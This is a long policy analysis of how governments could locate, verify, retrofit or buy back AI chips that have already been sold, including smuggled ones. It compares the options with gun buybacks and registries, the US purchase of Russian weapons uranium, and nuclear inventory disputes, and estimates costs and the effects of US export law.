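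Published tests of locating devices by timed signals have achieved median errors of less than 100 km. That is usually enough to identify the country but far too imprecise to find a building, since a circle with a 100 km radius covers about as much land as Belgium. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes timed signals as less precise than GPS but hard to fake, and puts the cost at under $1 million.

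This method depends on the chip's key staying secret. The timing shows only that something holding the key is near the landmark, so if an owner copied the key, another device could answer in the chip's place from a permitted country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. The tests were small, so it's too early to say how well this would work on millions of chips.

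### The CSET comparison

The most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explains its findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers looked at five kinds of method:

- physical inspections, in which somebody visits the chips;
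- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to the inspector;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, which are software for keeping track of equipment;
- geolocation, which can use GPS, the layout of the network around the chip, or timed signals.

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic about video. They list it with on-site visits and timed signals among the checks that could be working in about a year. Both views can be right if video is a stopgap, but it's a poor choice against smugglers who have allegedly already fooled inspectors in person with dummy servers.

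CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, timed signals and physical inspections, would detect per dollar. Timed signals did at least as well as inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use timed signals for most checks, plus a small number of physical inspections.

The result holds in all 10 million scenarios, but that is weaker evidence than it may seem because every scenario comes from the same model. The result is still unsurprising, since checking another chip costs almost nothing once the landmarks exist, whereas each inspection needs a person, a journey and the host's permission. Inspectors are also scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, carries out about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers a year for all controlled goods, according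 to IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. BIS has one export control officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

The bureau also doesn't always follow up on the checks it orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that BIS was not effectively monitoring checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong, and that managers had not made sure that the open checks they reviewed had taken place (Commerce OIG, 2026). So without timed signals, there may be hardly any checking.

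Even so, CSET expects fairly modest benefits. Timed signals would give investigators leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and would force smugglers to spend money evading the system. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling this would deter "unknowable", and says the aim of enforcement is to break up large smuggling rings so they divert fewer chips in future. A nonproliferation regime also has to deal with the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

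For chips without location-verification software, on-site inspection could easily cost less than remote checks. An H100 without the software can't reply to a landmark server, but an inspector on site can still read its serial number.

### Firmware updates

Many chips already sold could run a location check without new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says existing chips would need only a firmware update. This is probably true of recent Nvidia chips, but less so of older ones. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia has built its own location software on its chips' confidential computing features, which protect data and let a chip prove its identity. heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reports that the company planned it first for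 Blackwell. Any check on an A100 would be less trustworthy, because that chip came out before Nvidia offered confidential computing on its data-centre chips. An Nvidia update would not work on Huawei's chips.

Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were Blackwells, which are new enough to receive the update. But somebody has to install it, and Nvidia made its software optional. The buyer of a smuggled server gains nothing by installing it and can keep the server off the internet.

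Location checks would add very little for H20s that Nvidia sold to China legally, even if every owner agreed to them. An agreement on training would require knowing what those chips are computing, which the timed signals used to locate them don't reveal.

The check could still help to find smuggled chips indirectly if honest owners had to install it and a registry showed which chips should reply. Suppose sellers have shipped 3 million chips to permitted countries and smugglers have diverted 60,000 of them, or 2%. If none of the smuggled chips reply, and 3% of the honestly held chips also fail to reply because they are broken, in storage or behind a faulty network, investigators would have about 148,000 chips to look into. Roughly 40% of those would be smuggled, compared with about 2% of a random sample. If 2,000 chips from one order all failed to reply, investigators would also know which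 buyer to question first.

However, they would learn only who last held the chips lawfully, not where the chips are now. This is the same information Gigabyte got from the serial numbers on its Blackwell servers, except that nobody would have to find a server in China first.

One proposal is to bundle the location software with security patches so that unwilling owners have a reason to install it. Cloud companies would probably accept this, since they run other people's programs and need to fix flaws quickly. But the owners who most need patches would be the easiest to regulate anyway. A hidden cluster with a single user and no outside connection can run unpatched software for years. The chips would also have to reject older firmware, or an owner could install the patches and later go back to a version without the location check.

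### Switching chips off

A chip keeps working whether or not it answers a location check. To reduce a hidden project's computing power, a control would have to stop any chip that doesn't get permission to run. IAPS suggests that regulators could one day remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, planned a bill to stop chips without a proper export licence from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

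A chip could, for example, come with permission to run for 90 days and need a signed renewal after that. A smuggler who kept such a chip offline could use it for at most 90 days. This would counter smuggling, but only for chips with the lock built in before sale. An H100 that starts up today without needing permission will continue to do so unless its owner installs firmware that can disable it, and hardly anyone would choose to.

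Such a lock would also give whoever issues the renewals great power over everyone else's computing. A Chinese company would not want to depend on an American renewal, and neither country would accept an agreement that used a lock only the other could open. Attackers who stole the signing key could keep forbidden chips running, or perhaps shut down lawful ones.

### Retrofits

Firmware controls don't help verifiers who don't trust the chip the firmware runs on. A retrofit would instead place existing hardware in a secure enclosure that monitors its activity and shows whether anyone has opened it. In principle this could work for A100s, TPUs and Huawei's chips as well as new Nvidia ones. It could also suit verifiers who suspect that a chip's maker has helped its own government cheat.

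Technicians need physical access to every server to fit an enclosure. Developing the enclosures would take an estimated one to two years, and producing and fitting them about another year. A regime that started work on the day of an agreement would therefore have to rely on inspectors and seals for its first two or three years. If work started before the agreement, this period could be much shorter.

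Labour probably wouldn't be the main constraint on a retrofit. Suppose that 5 million chips sit in 625,000 servers and that fitting each enclosure takes two hours. About 700 full-time technicians could finish in a year, or sooner if governments had already gathered the chips into a few large facilities. But technicians can only work where the owner and the government let them in. A retrofit makes declared chips easier to trust, which matters a lot between two governments that suspect each other, but it doesn't help with chips in a warehouse that neither inspectors nor technicians know about.

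### Waiting for controlled chips to take over

Governments could also leave old chips alone and require controls on every new one. How long the controlled chips would take to dominate depends mainly on growth. Suppose that the world starts with 45 million H100e of uncontrolled chips, its likely stock at the end of 2026, and loses 9% of them a year, while every new chip has a working control:

| World total | Controlled chips reach 50% | 90% | 99% | Old chips still working at 99% |
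|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 8 months | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 29 million H100e |
| Grows 1.5 times a year | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years | 19 million H100e |
| Stays constant | 7 years | 24 years | 49 years | 450,000 H100e |

At the recent growth rate, new chips would soon make up most of the world's computing power. A company that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to use controlled chips within two or three years, which is a good argument for starting controls early. But even when 99% of the world's computing power was under control, the other 1% would be 29 million H100e, more than the computing power of all the AI chips that existed at the end of 2025.

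### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The main American attempt to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that a "mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, so timed signals are only one option. The Commerce Department would decide which to require and would have up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two good objections. Periodic audits give owners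 time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and the deadlines are too long. At the recent growth rate, the chips sold worldwide in that year would have more computing power than all those sold before it.

The committee's text applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On a plain reading, an old H100 would come under the requirement if its owner in Malaysia sold it to another Malaysian company, but not if the owner kept it. The act would therefore cover some existing chips when they are resold, though smugglers who ignore the existing export rules would presumably ignore this one too.

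The act would not give anybody a way to switch off a diverted chip, so a chip in Shenzhen would keep working after it failed its location check. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the act, points to a clause stating that the act does not require kill switches or geofencing (limits on where a chip will work). The group also says the location software would not reveal which models a chip was training or what data it was processing. These limits make the act easier to pass.

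Chip companies have questioned whether the checks can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions (summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

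Foster wants the act to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation isn't strong evidence. Nvidia's own product is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. The basic check is therefore clearly feasible, but it hasn't been tested against owners who want to hide their chips, since the tool is meant for customers who want to find their own.

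The act's best chance of becoming law is now the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The act is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed for the first time a group of measures to tighten controls on chip sales to China (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Negotiators expected to publish the defence bill's final text in December. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licences to *operate* advanced GPUs. Such a requirement could in principle apply to chips sold years ago, but only where American law can reach the operator.

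### Reaching installed chips through their operators

The US government has already tried to control who uses chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e abroad, which shows how much such controls could matter. A location check can't help here, because the chips are where they should be. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's cloud customers or training models for a middleman linked to China. The company that runs the data centre can find out much more about its customers than it's possible to learn from a landmark server.

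On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement to November 2023. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia could therefore be full of chips that lacked the required licence.

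BIS had the chance to restrict installed chips on a large scale, but chose not to act against most of these data centres. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) reports that BIS guidance let genuine operators that otherwise follow the rules keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips "until further notice". They would hardly have needed this permission if US law did not apply to chips after delivery. American export rules forbid people to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, so the government can legally restrict the use of at least some installed chips.

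A broader rule took effect on 19 November. BIS's *News and Updates* presents it as a way to stop companies from remotely using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new limits on sales to data centres run by third parties, and licence requirements for five more countries. These measures mainly control future sales. They don't clearly extend to chips that reached their data centres before 19 November, so it would be unwise to count those chips as under control.

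The rule could still affect older chips indirectly. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation has good reason to vet who rents its H100s if the wrong customer could lose it a licence. This pressure works on companies that need more American chips, and it would weaken if they could buy good enough ones from Huawei. It doesn't affect the owner of a hidden cluster in China who never expected to get a licence.

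## Precedents from other fields: registers and buybacks of guns and nuclear material

If nobody can switch off an old chip remotely, somebody has to persuade or force its owner to declare it or hand it over. Governments have tried this with other goods that spread before they were regulated. Australia and New Zealand bought back guns, Canada registered them, and the United States bought uranium from Russian nuclear weapons. Inspectors also worked out how much uranium South Africa had enriched, and diplomats have argued for three decades about whether a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons should cover existing stocks.

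### Gun buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019 each banned most semi-automatic guns after a mass shooting. Owners could hand in newly banned guns for money during an amnesty, after which they could be prosecuted for keeping them. The figures below come from two official audits, the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) and the New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020).

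| | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated stock of banned guns | 1.5 million | 55,000 to 240,000 |
| Guns surrendered or modified | 640,000 | 61,332 |
| Share of the estimate | 43% | 26% to 112% |
| Compensation to owners | A$304 million | about NZ$120 million |
| Cost of running the scheme | A$57 million | up to NZ$35 million |

The shares depend on estimates of the stock, which were poor. Australian officials added up figures from the states, some of which had never registered guns. A survey found that at least 467,000 people owned a banned gun, but the department in charge thought the result unreliable and set no target. The auditors concluded that this made it hard to judge how well the scheme had worked.

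New Zealand's police started from a guess of about 1.2 million guns of all kinds and assumed that 5% to 20% of them were now illegal. Economists who reviewed the estimates had little confidence in them and doubted that better data would help much. One reason was that an owner could turn a legal gun into a banned one by adding a large magazine. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create the same difficulty for chips, because connecting two permitted clusters of 16 H100s makes a forbidden one.

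New Zealand police did have records of one type of gun, military-style semi-automatics, whose owners had needed a special permit. The records listed 15,037 of them. By February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009, and another 4,211 were going through the buyback or a permit application. Police could follow up the remaining 817, about 5%, one by one. They couldn't tell whether they had collected most of the other banned guns or less than a quarter of them.

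The records probably contributed to the high compliance, since these owners knew the police had a record of their guns. But people who had gone to the trouble of getting a special permit may also have been unusually law-abiding.

At Australia's 43% recovery rate, about 376,000 of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 would remain outside control. Even at New Zealand's 95%, 33,000 would remain, enough to reach the loosest proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP in about a year if somebody gathered them all. Smuggled chips are also much more like the guns without records than the registered ones.

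Australia's scheme also brought in items nobody had planned for. Owners turned in machine guns and rocket launchers that had been illegal for years, and an official told the states that the federal government would pay for those too, although the law didn't allow it. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon, and a dealer in Tasmania claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. Parliament had to change the law afterwards. The organizers of a chip buyback should expect to receive broken circuit boards, and would need to set a price for them, or a rule against paying, before it opened.

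The episode raises the harder question of whether to pay people for goods they hold illegally. Australia's unintended payments did bring in some dangerous weapons. For the country's new buyback, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme* offers compensation only for lawfully held guns. People with illegal guns can surrender them under an amnesty but receive no payment. Refusing to pay for smuggled chips would avoid rewarding smugglers' customers, but an amnesty alone gives those customers very little reason to give up a machine worth $250,000.

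### Canada's registry and its abolition

Canada chose to register guns instead of buying them. A 1995 law required owners to register every gun by the start of 2003. To check compliance, the government needed an independent estimate of the number of guns, which GPC Research's *Fall 2001 Estimate of Firearms in Canada* provided. Interviewers telephoned 3,011 gun owners, who had 3.22 guns each on average. An earlier survey had put the number of owners at up to 2.46 million, so the total came to 7.92 million guns. Leaving out just three big collectors lowered the total to 7.46 million.

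The number of registered guns in Canada rose from about 530,000 at the end of 2000 to 6.98 million at the end of 2004, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Firearm Statistics*. The 2004 count is 88% of the higher estimate of all guns in the country and 94% of the lower one, more than double Australia's 43%. However, someone who keeps a gun off the register may well deny owning it in a telephone survey. The survey would then miss the same guns as the registry, and the true registered share would be lower.

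Many of the entries were also unreliable. To encourage people to register before the deadline, officials had accepted incomplete, unchecked descriptions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) reports that by October 2004 only 27% of registered guns had been verified. Of the almost 142,000 guns first verified when they later changed hands, 12% had the wrong make on record and 3% the wrong serial number. About half of the 1.2 million guns in an older register had never been entered in the new one. Some of these presumably belonged to owners who didn't comply, but nobody could tell how many, because many of the old records were already outdated or wrong.

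A computer can read a chip's number, so chips would be easier to record accurately than guns, which need a volunteer to interpret the markings on the barrel. But governments would be just as tempted to accept poor entries to meet a deadline, and Scher and colleagues would give them only 120 days.

The cost of Canada's gun registry became a scandal. In 1995 the government forecast that it would spend C$119 million and collect C$117 million in fees, for a net cost of C$2 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The actual net cost reached C$946 million by March 2005, although this included licensing owners as well as registering guns. A later police evaluation put the yearly running cost at only C$1.1 million to C$3.6 million, according to *RCMP report* in Maclean's.

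Cost is a weak objection to a chip registry. Even the scandalous cost of Canada's gun registry works out to about C$135 per registered gun, well under 1% of the price of an H100. The number of AI chips is also in the same range as the number of Canadian guns, or a few times larger.

Politics is a stronger threat to a register. Canada's Parliament abolished the registration of ordinary rifles and shotguns in April 2012, when the system held about 7.5 million records. Starting that October, officials overwrote the electronic records, except those for Quebec and for public agencies, according to the RCMP's *Audit of the Destruction of Electronic Records Pertaining to the Transitional Provisions* (2013).

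Eight years later the government banned a long list of assault-style guns and no longer knew how many there were. Public Safety Canada (2025) put the number at about 150,000. Roughly 110,000 of those were in classes that owners still had to register. Officials guessed the other 40,000 or so by taking records from 2012 and adding 25% for market growth. The gun industry's estimate of the unregistered guns was about ten times higher. Its total, reported by Global News, was 518,000, and nearly all of the difference from the government's total comes from guns without records.

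The buyback for these guns has had a weak response. The government set aside C$248.6 million, enough for about 136,000 guns, according to CP24's *Federal gun buyback program will likely miss mark* (2026). By the 31 March 2026 deadline, owners had declared more than 67,000, including just over 10,000 in the last few days (Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026)). Owners may have been waiting for the courts, because the Supreme Court had agreed in March to hear a challenge to the ban. The government then extended the amnesty, and in June was still collecting guns, with no final total, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Chip owners who expected an agreement to collapse within a year or two would have the same reason to wait.

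### The purchase of Russian uranium

Under a 1993 agreement, the United States bought 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons and military stockpiles. Before shipping it, Russian plants diluted it into reactor fuel, which can't be used in a bomb. They were processing 30 tonnes a year by 2000, and the 500 tonnes made 15,200 tonnes of fuel, according to the Arms Control Association. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013) reports that the last shipment arrived in December 2013. At one time this fuel generated nearly 10% of American electricity.

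Russia earned about $17 billion, or $34,000 per kilogram of weapons uranium, according to The Moscow Times' *Uranium Shipment Signals End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal* (2013). The US recovered most of its outlay by selling the fuel to power companies. A chip buyback could recover money in a similar way if the buyer rented out working H100s from a monitored data centre instead of scrapping them. At the late November rent of $2.95 an hour, a fully booked H100 brings in almost $26,000 a year before costs.

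The deal is often called one of the most successful nonproliferation programmes, and it delivered everything the two governments had agreed. Monitors worked in both countries, and Thomas (2013), in *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, explains that the checks at American plants would continue until the last of the Russian material had left them. But the monitors tracked only the 500 tonnes that Russia had chosen to sell, so their checks could not show how much it kept. Russia has never published its total, and outside estimates of the remainder run to several hundred tonnes, with an uncertainty of more than a hundred.

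The uranium purchase worked because the only seller was a government that was short of cash and had far more uranium than it needed for the weapons it meant to keep. China's government might likewise agree to sell or scrap old A100s, but this does not imply that it would sell the chips it most wants.

### South Africa's past production

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material. The IAEA had to establish whether the declaration was complete, although it had never inspected the enrichment plant while the plant was making uranium for weapons.

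Its inspectors did this by working through years of operating records. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits the uranium into a small amount of product with much more of this isotope and a large amount of waste with less, so the inspectors could check that

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If the records showed more going in than coming out, some of the product might be missing. The figures didn't balance at first, but after more work, much of it on the waste, the agency concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, given the normal uncertainty in such data.

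That uncertainty can be large. If a plant has left 1,000 tonnes of waste and the waste's measured uranium-235 content is off by a hundredth of a percentage point, the error is 100 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for two weapons of the South African type. South Africa's exact stock is confidential, so a reader can't calculate the share that might be missing. The agency has never published a separate cost for the work.

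The equivalent for chips would be to compare makers' shipments with the number of chips declared, failed and scrapped. This should be easier in some ways, because inspectors can count chips individually and check their serial numbers. Scrapped chips correspond to the waste, but if owners threw away a million without keeping records, inspectors would have no equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of waste to go back and measure.

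South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed. It had decided to give up its weapons, kept the plant's production records and let the agency visit sites it hadn't declared. Iraq, by contrast, came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection at about the same time, and Baker describes how the shock led governments to greatly strengthen the inspection system. The South African method is good for confirming an honest declaration but would be much less effective against a government that had forged its records.

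### The dispute over existing stocks

In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. More than thirty years later there is still no treaty. One main reason is that governments disagree about whether it should cover the material they already have, which includes well over a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium worldwide.

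The established nuclear powers and India have wanted a ban only on future production of nuclear material for weapons. Pakistan objects that this would permanently preserve India's larger stock. In 1995 a Canadian diplomat, Gerald Shannon, found a formula that let negotiators start without settling whether the ban would cover existing stocks, but the negotiating body in Geneva works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked talks there since 2009.

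A freeze on chip production would have the same problem. If it did not cover existing chips, the United States would keep about seven times as much AI computing power as China, by Epoch AI's estimates, and China could reasonably object as Pakistan does. If the agreement also covered existing chips, the United States would object instead, because it has far more of them to put under inspection.

A treaty that bans only new production of uranium can also be hard to verify, because an inspector who finds undeclared material can't always tell whether it was made before or after the ban. Chips are easier to date, because the maker can normally do so from the serial number or model.

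Other arms-control treaties covered existing weapons. Baker describes how the United States and the Soviet Union reported the numbers, types and locations of the weapons their treaties limited, and inspected each other's arsenals. The strongest of these systems had no known major failure. The two sides accepted inspections for medium-range missiles first and for the more important long-range ones later. Their arsenals were of comparable size, so neither was giving up a large lead. Missile silos are also much easier to see from space than a room containing 32 H100s.

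### What the smuggled chips would cost

Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $31,250 per H100, at which 660,000 of them would cost $21 billion. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth $2.5 billion and contained about 141,000 H100e, which is $17,700 per H100e. At that lower price, all of the smuggled stock would cost $12 billion.

These two prices differ less than they seem to. Epoch AI counts 80,000 physical chips in the Supermicro case, or $31,250 per *chip*, the same as for the H100s. That match isn't independent evidence if Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from a typical price. Many of the Supermicro chips were faster models that count as more than one H100e, which lowers their price per H100e. The lower total is probably closer for 2025, because the higher one counts every H100e as a separate H100.

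Black-market prices in China then more than doubled in the first half of 2026, as the *Financial Times* reported. The stock may have grown too, to about 1.14 million H100e if smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as in 2025:

| Price assumption | Per H100e | 660,000 H100e | 1.14 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every H100e is an H100 at the 2025 price | $31,250 | $21 billion | $36 billion |
| Supermicro mix of chips | $17,700 | $12 billion | $20 billion |
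| Supermicro mix at twice the price | $35,500 | $23 billion | $40 billion |

The most realistic estimate of what a buyback would cost today is roughly $23 billion to $40 billion, excluding administration, transport and any effect of the buyback on prices. A large government could afford this. The lower end is about three weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

Buying the entire world stock would be a different matter. At the Supermicro price, 45 million H100e would cost about $800 billion.

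### When owners would sell

A buyback is only useful if the buyer can reach the owners. Australia and New Zealand bought guns from their own residents, so they could advertise to owners and prosecute those who kept their guns. An American official with $23 billion to spend could not advertise to or prosecute the owner of an unrecorded warehouse in Shenzhen. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so the official could try to buy them through brokers, but the Chinese government could stop this at any time. If China joined an agreement, its own officials could run the buyback and would have a reasonable chance of reaching the universities and small companies that bought a few servers each.

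The offer also has to exceed what the chips are worth in use. This was easier with many guns because their owners rarely used them. In the Canadian survey, 61% of owners said they used their guns at most once a year. AI chips often run around the clock. If running costs and idle time take half of an H100's rent, then at $2.95 an hour the owner keeps about $13,000 a year. If that income falls by 30% each year, it adds up to roughly $33,000 over four years, so an owner offered the 2025 purchase price for a used chip would do slightly better by keeping it. If rents stay level, the four-year total is about $52,000.

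A buyback also requires cutting off new supply. In the gun schemes, a sporting shooter could spend the money on another gun, but no longer on a semi-automatic one. A chip owner might be able to buy better chips. The owner of 1,000 H100s who sold them for $31,250 each would have $31 million, which at the average price for early 2025 would buy about 840 Blackwell chips with the computing power of 2,100 H100s. Smugglers could also buy chips in a permitted country and sell them to the government at the higher Chinese price.

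A cut-off date would limit this. Australia paid dealers for their stock at the retail prices of 1 March 1996, before the shooting that led to the ban. A chip scheme could refuse to pay for anything made after its announcement, and check serial numbers with the manufacturer. Smugglers could still bring in older chips from permitted countries and sell them as if they had always been there. A single worldwide price would remove most of the profit from doing so, and the Australian states agreed on a common price list for the same reason.

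### Compensation without a purchase

Moving chips to monitored data centres is cheaper than buying them. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, owners of small clusters would keep ownership of the chips they move and use them remotely.

A government could pay to move the chips and then host them for free. At 14 cents an hour, four years of electricity for an H100 cost about $4,900, compared with $31,250 to buy the chip. Buildings and staff would add to this, but hosting should still cost much less than buying. The offer would suit owners who mainly want the computing, such as a university that may be glad to stop paying for power and cooling. It would not appeal to an owner who wants to keep the chips' work secret.

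American law would affect how much the government owed. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually set this at market value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this duty covers movable goods as well as land. It also held that the government had taken growers' raisins even though the growers kept a share in any later profit. So a company that lost control of its chips might still have a claim even if it kept legal title. Letting the company keep remote access would weaken the claim and reduce any payment.

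The government might argue that it was banning a dangerous use of property, not taking the property. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court refused compensation to owners who had to destroy or surrender their bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster. It reasoned that federal law already restricted machine guns when the owners bought the devices. Someone who bought H100s in Texas in 2024 broke no such rule, so that reasoning may not help the government much. Owners of chips seized because of a crime, such as illegal export, would normally get no compensation.

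The difference could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If 72% of the world's 45 million H100e are in the United States, buying those at the Supermicro price would cost about $570 billion. Most of them are in data centres large enough that the draft agreement would let the chips stay there. Their owners could still claim compensation for business lost to limits on training, and no court has ruled on a closely similar claim.

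### Differences between chips, guns and uranium

A rifle from 1996 still shoots as well as it did then, and weapons uranium lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so a government that buys either removes it for good. Buying a chip only removes the years it would have kept working. If 9% of chips fail each year, the average one has about 11 years left, and at 3% it has about 33, so a purchase achieves a lot even at the higher failure rate. But a buyback that took a decade to organise would have considerably fewer working chips left to buy.

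Performance works in a less obvious way. Guns and bombs need no software, whereas better training methods can make an old chip more capable each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold. A similar advance after a buyback would make each remaining chip worth seven, as if the government had bought back nothing and the other six-sevenths of the stock had returned. (That is exact only if the buyback had recovered 86%.)

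Chips also lose much of their use for training when they are scattered, whereas each gun that an amnesty misses can still kill somebody. Nobody can train a large model on 10,000 H100s split among 5,000 owners. A buyback could therefore succeed without collecting every chip, provided that nobody gathered the rest. But the people most willing to sell would probably be those with a few spare servers, and an organisation that had spent two years assembling a secret cluster would be the least willing.

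The price offered in a buyback may hardly matter to a government. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e costs about $1.8 billion at the Supermicro price. An offer of $18 billion, ten times as much, would be small compared with the military budget of any state able to build such a cluster, and a state that thought the cluster might decide its future would turn down the offer. Russia sold uranium for twenty years and kept its nuclear weapons. South Africa gave up all six of its nuclear weapons without payment because its government had decided it no longer wanted them.
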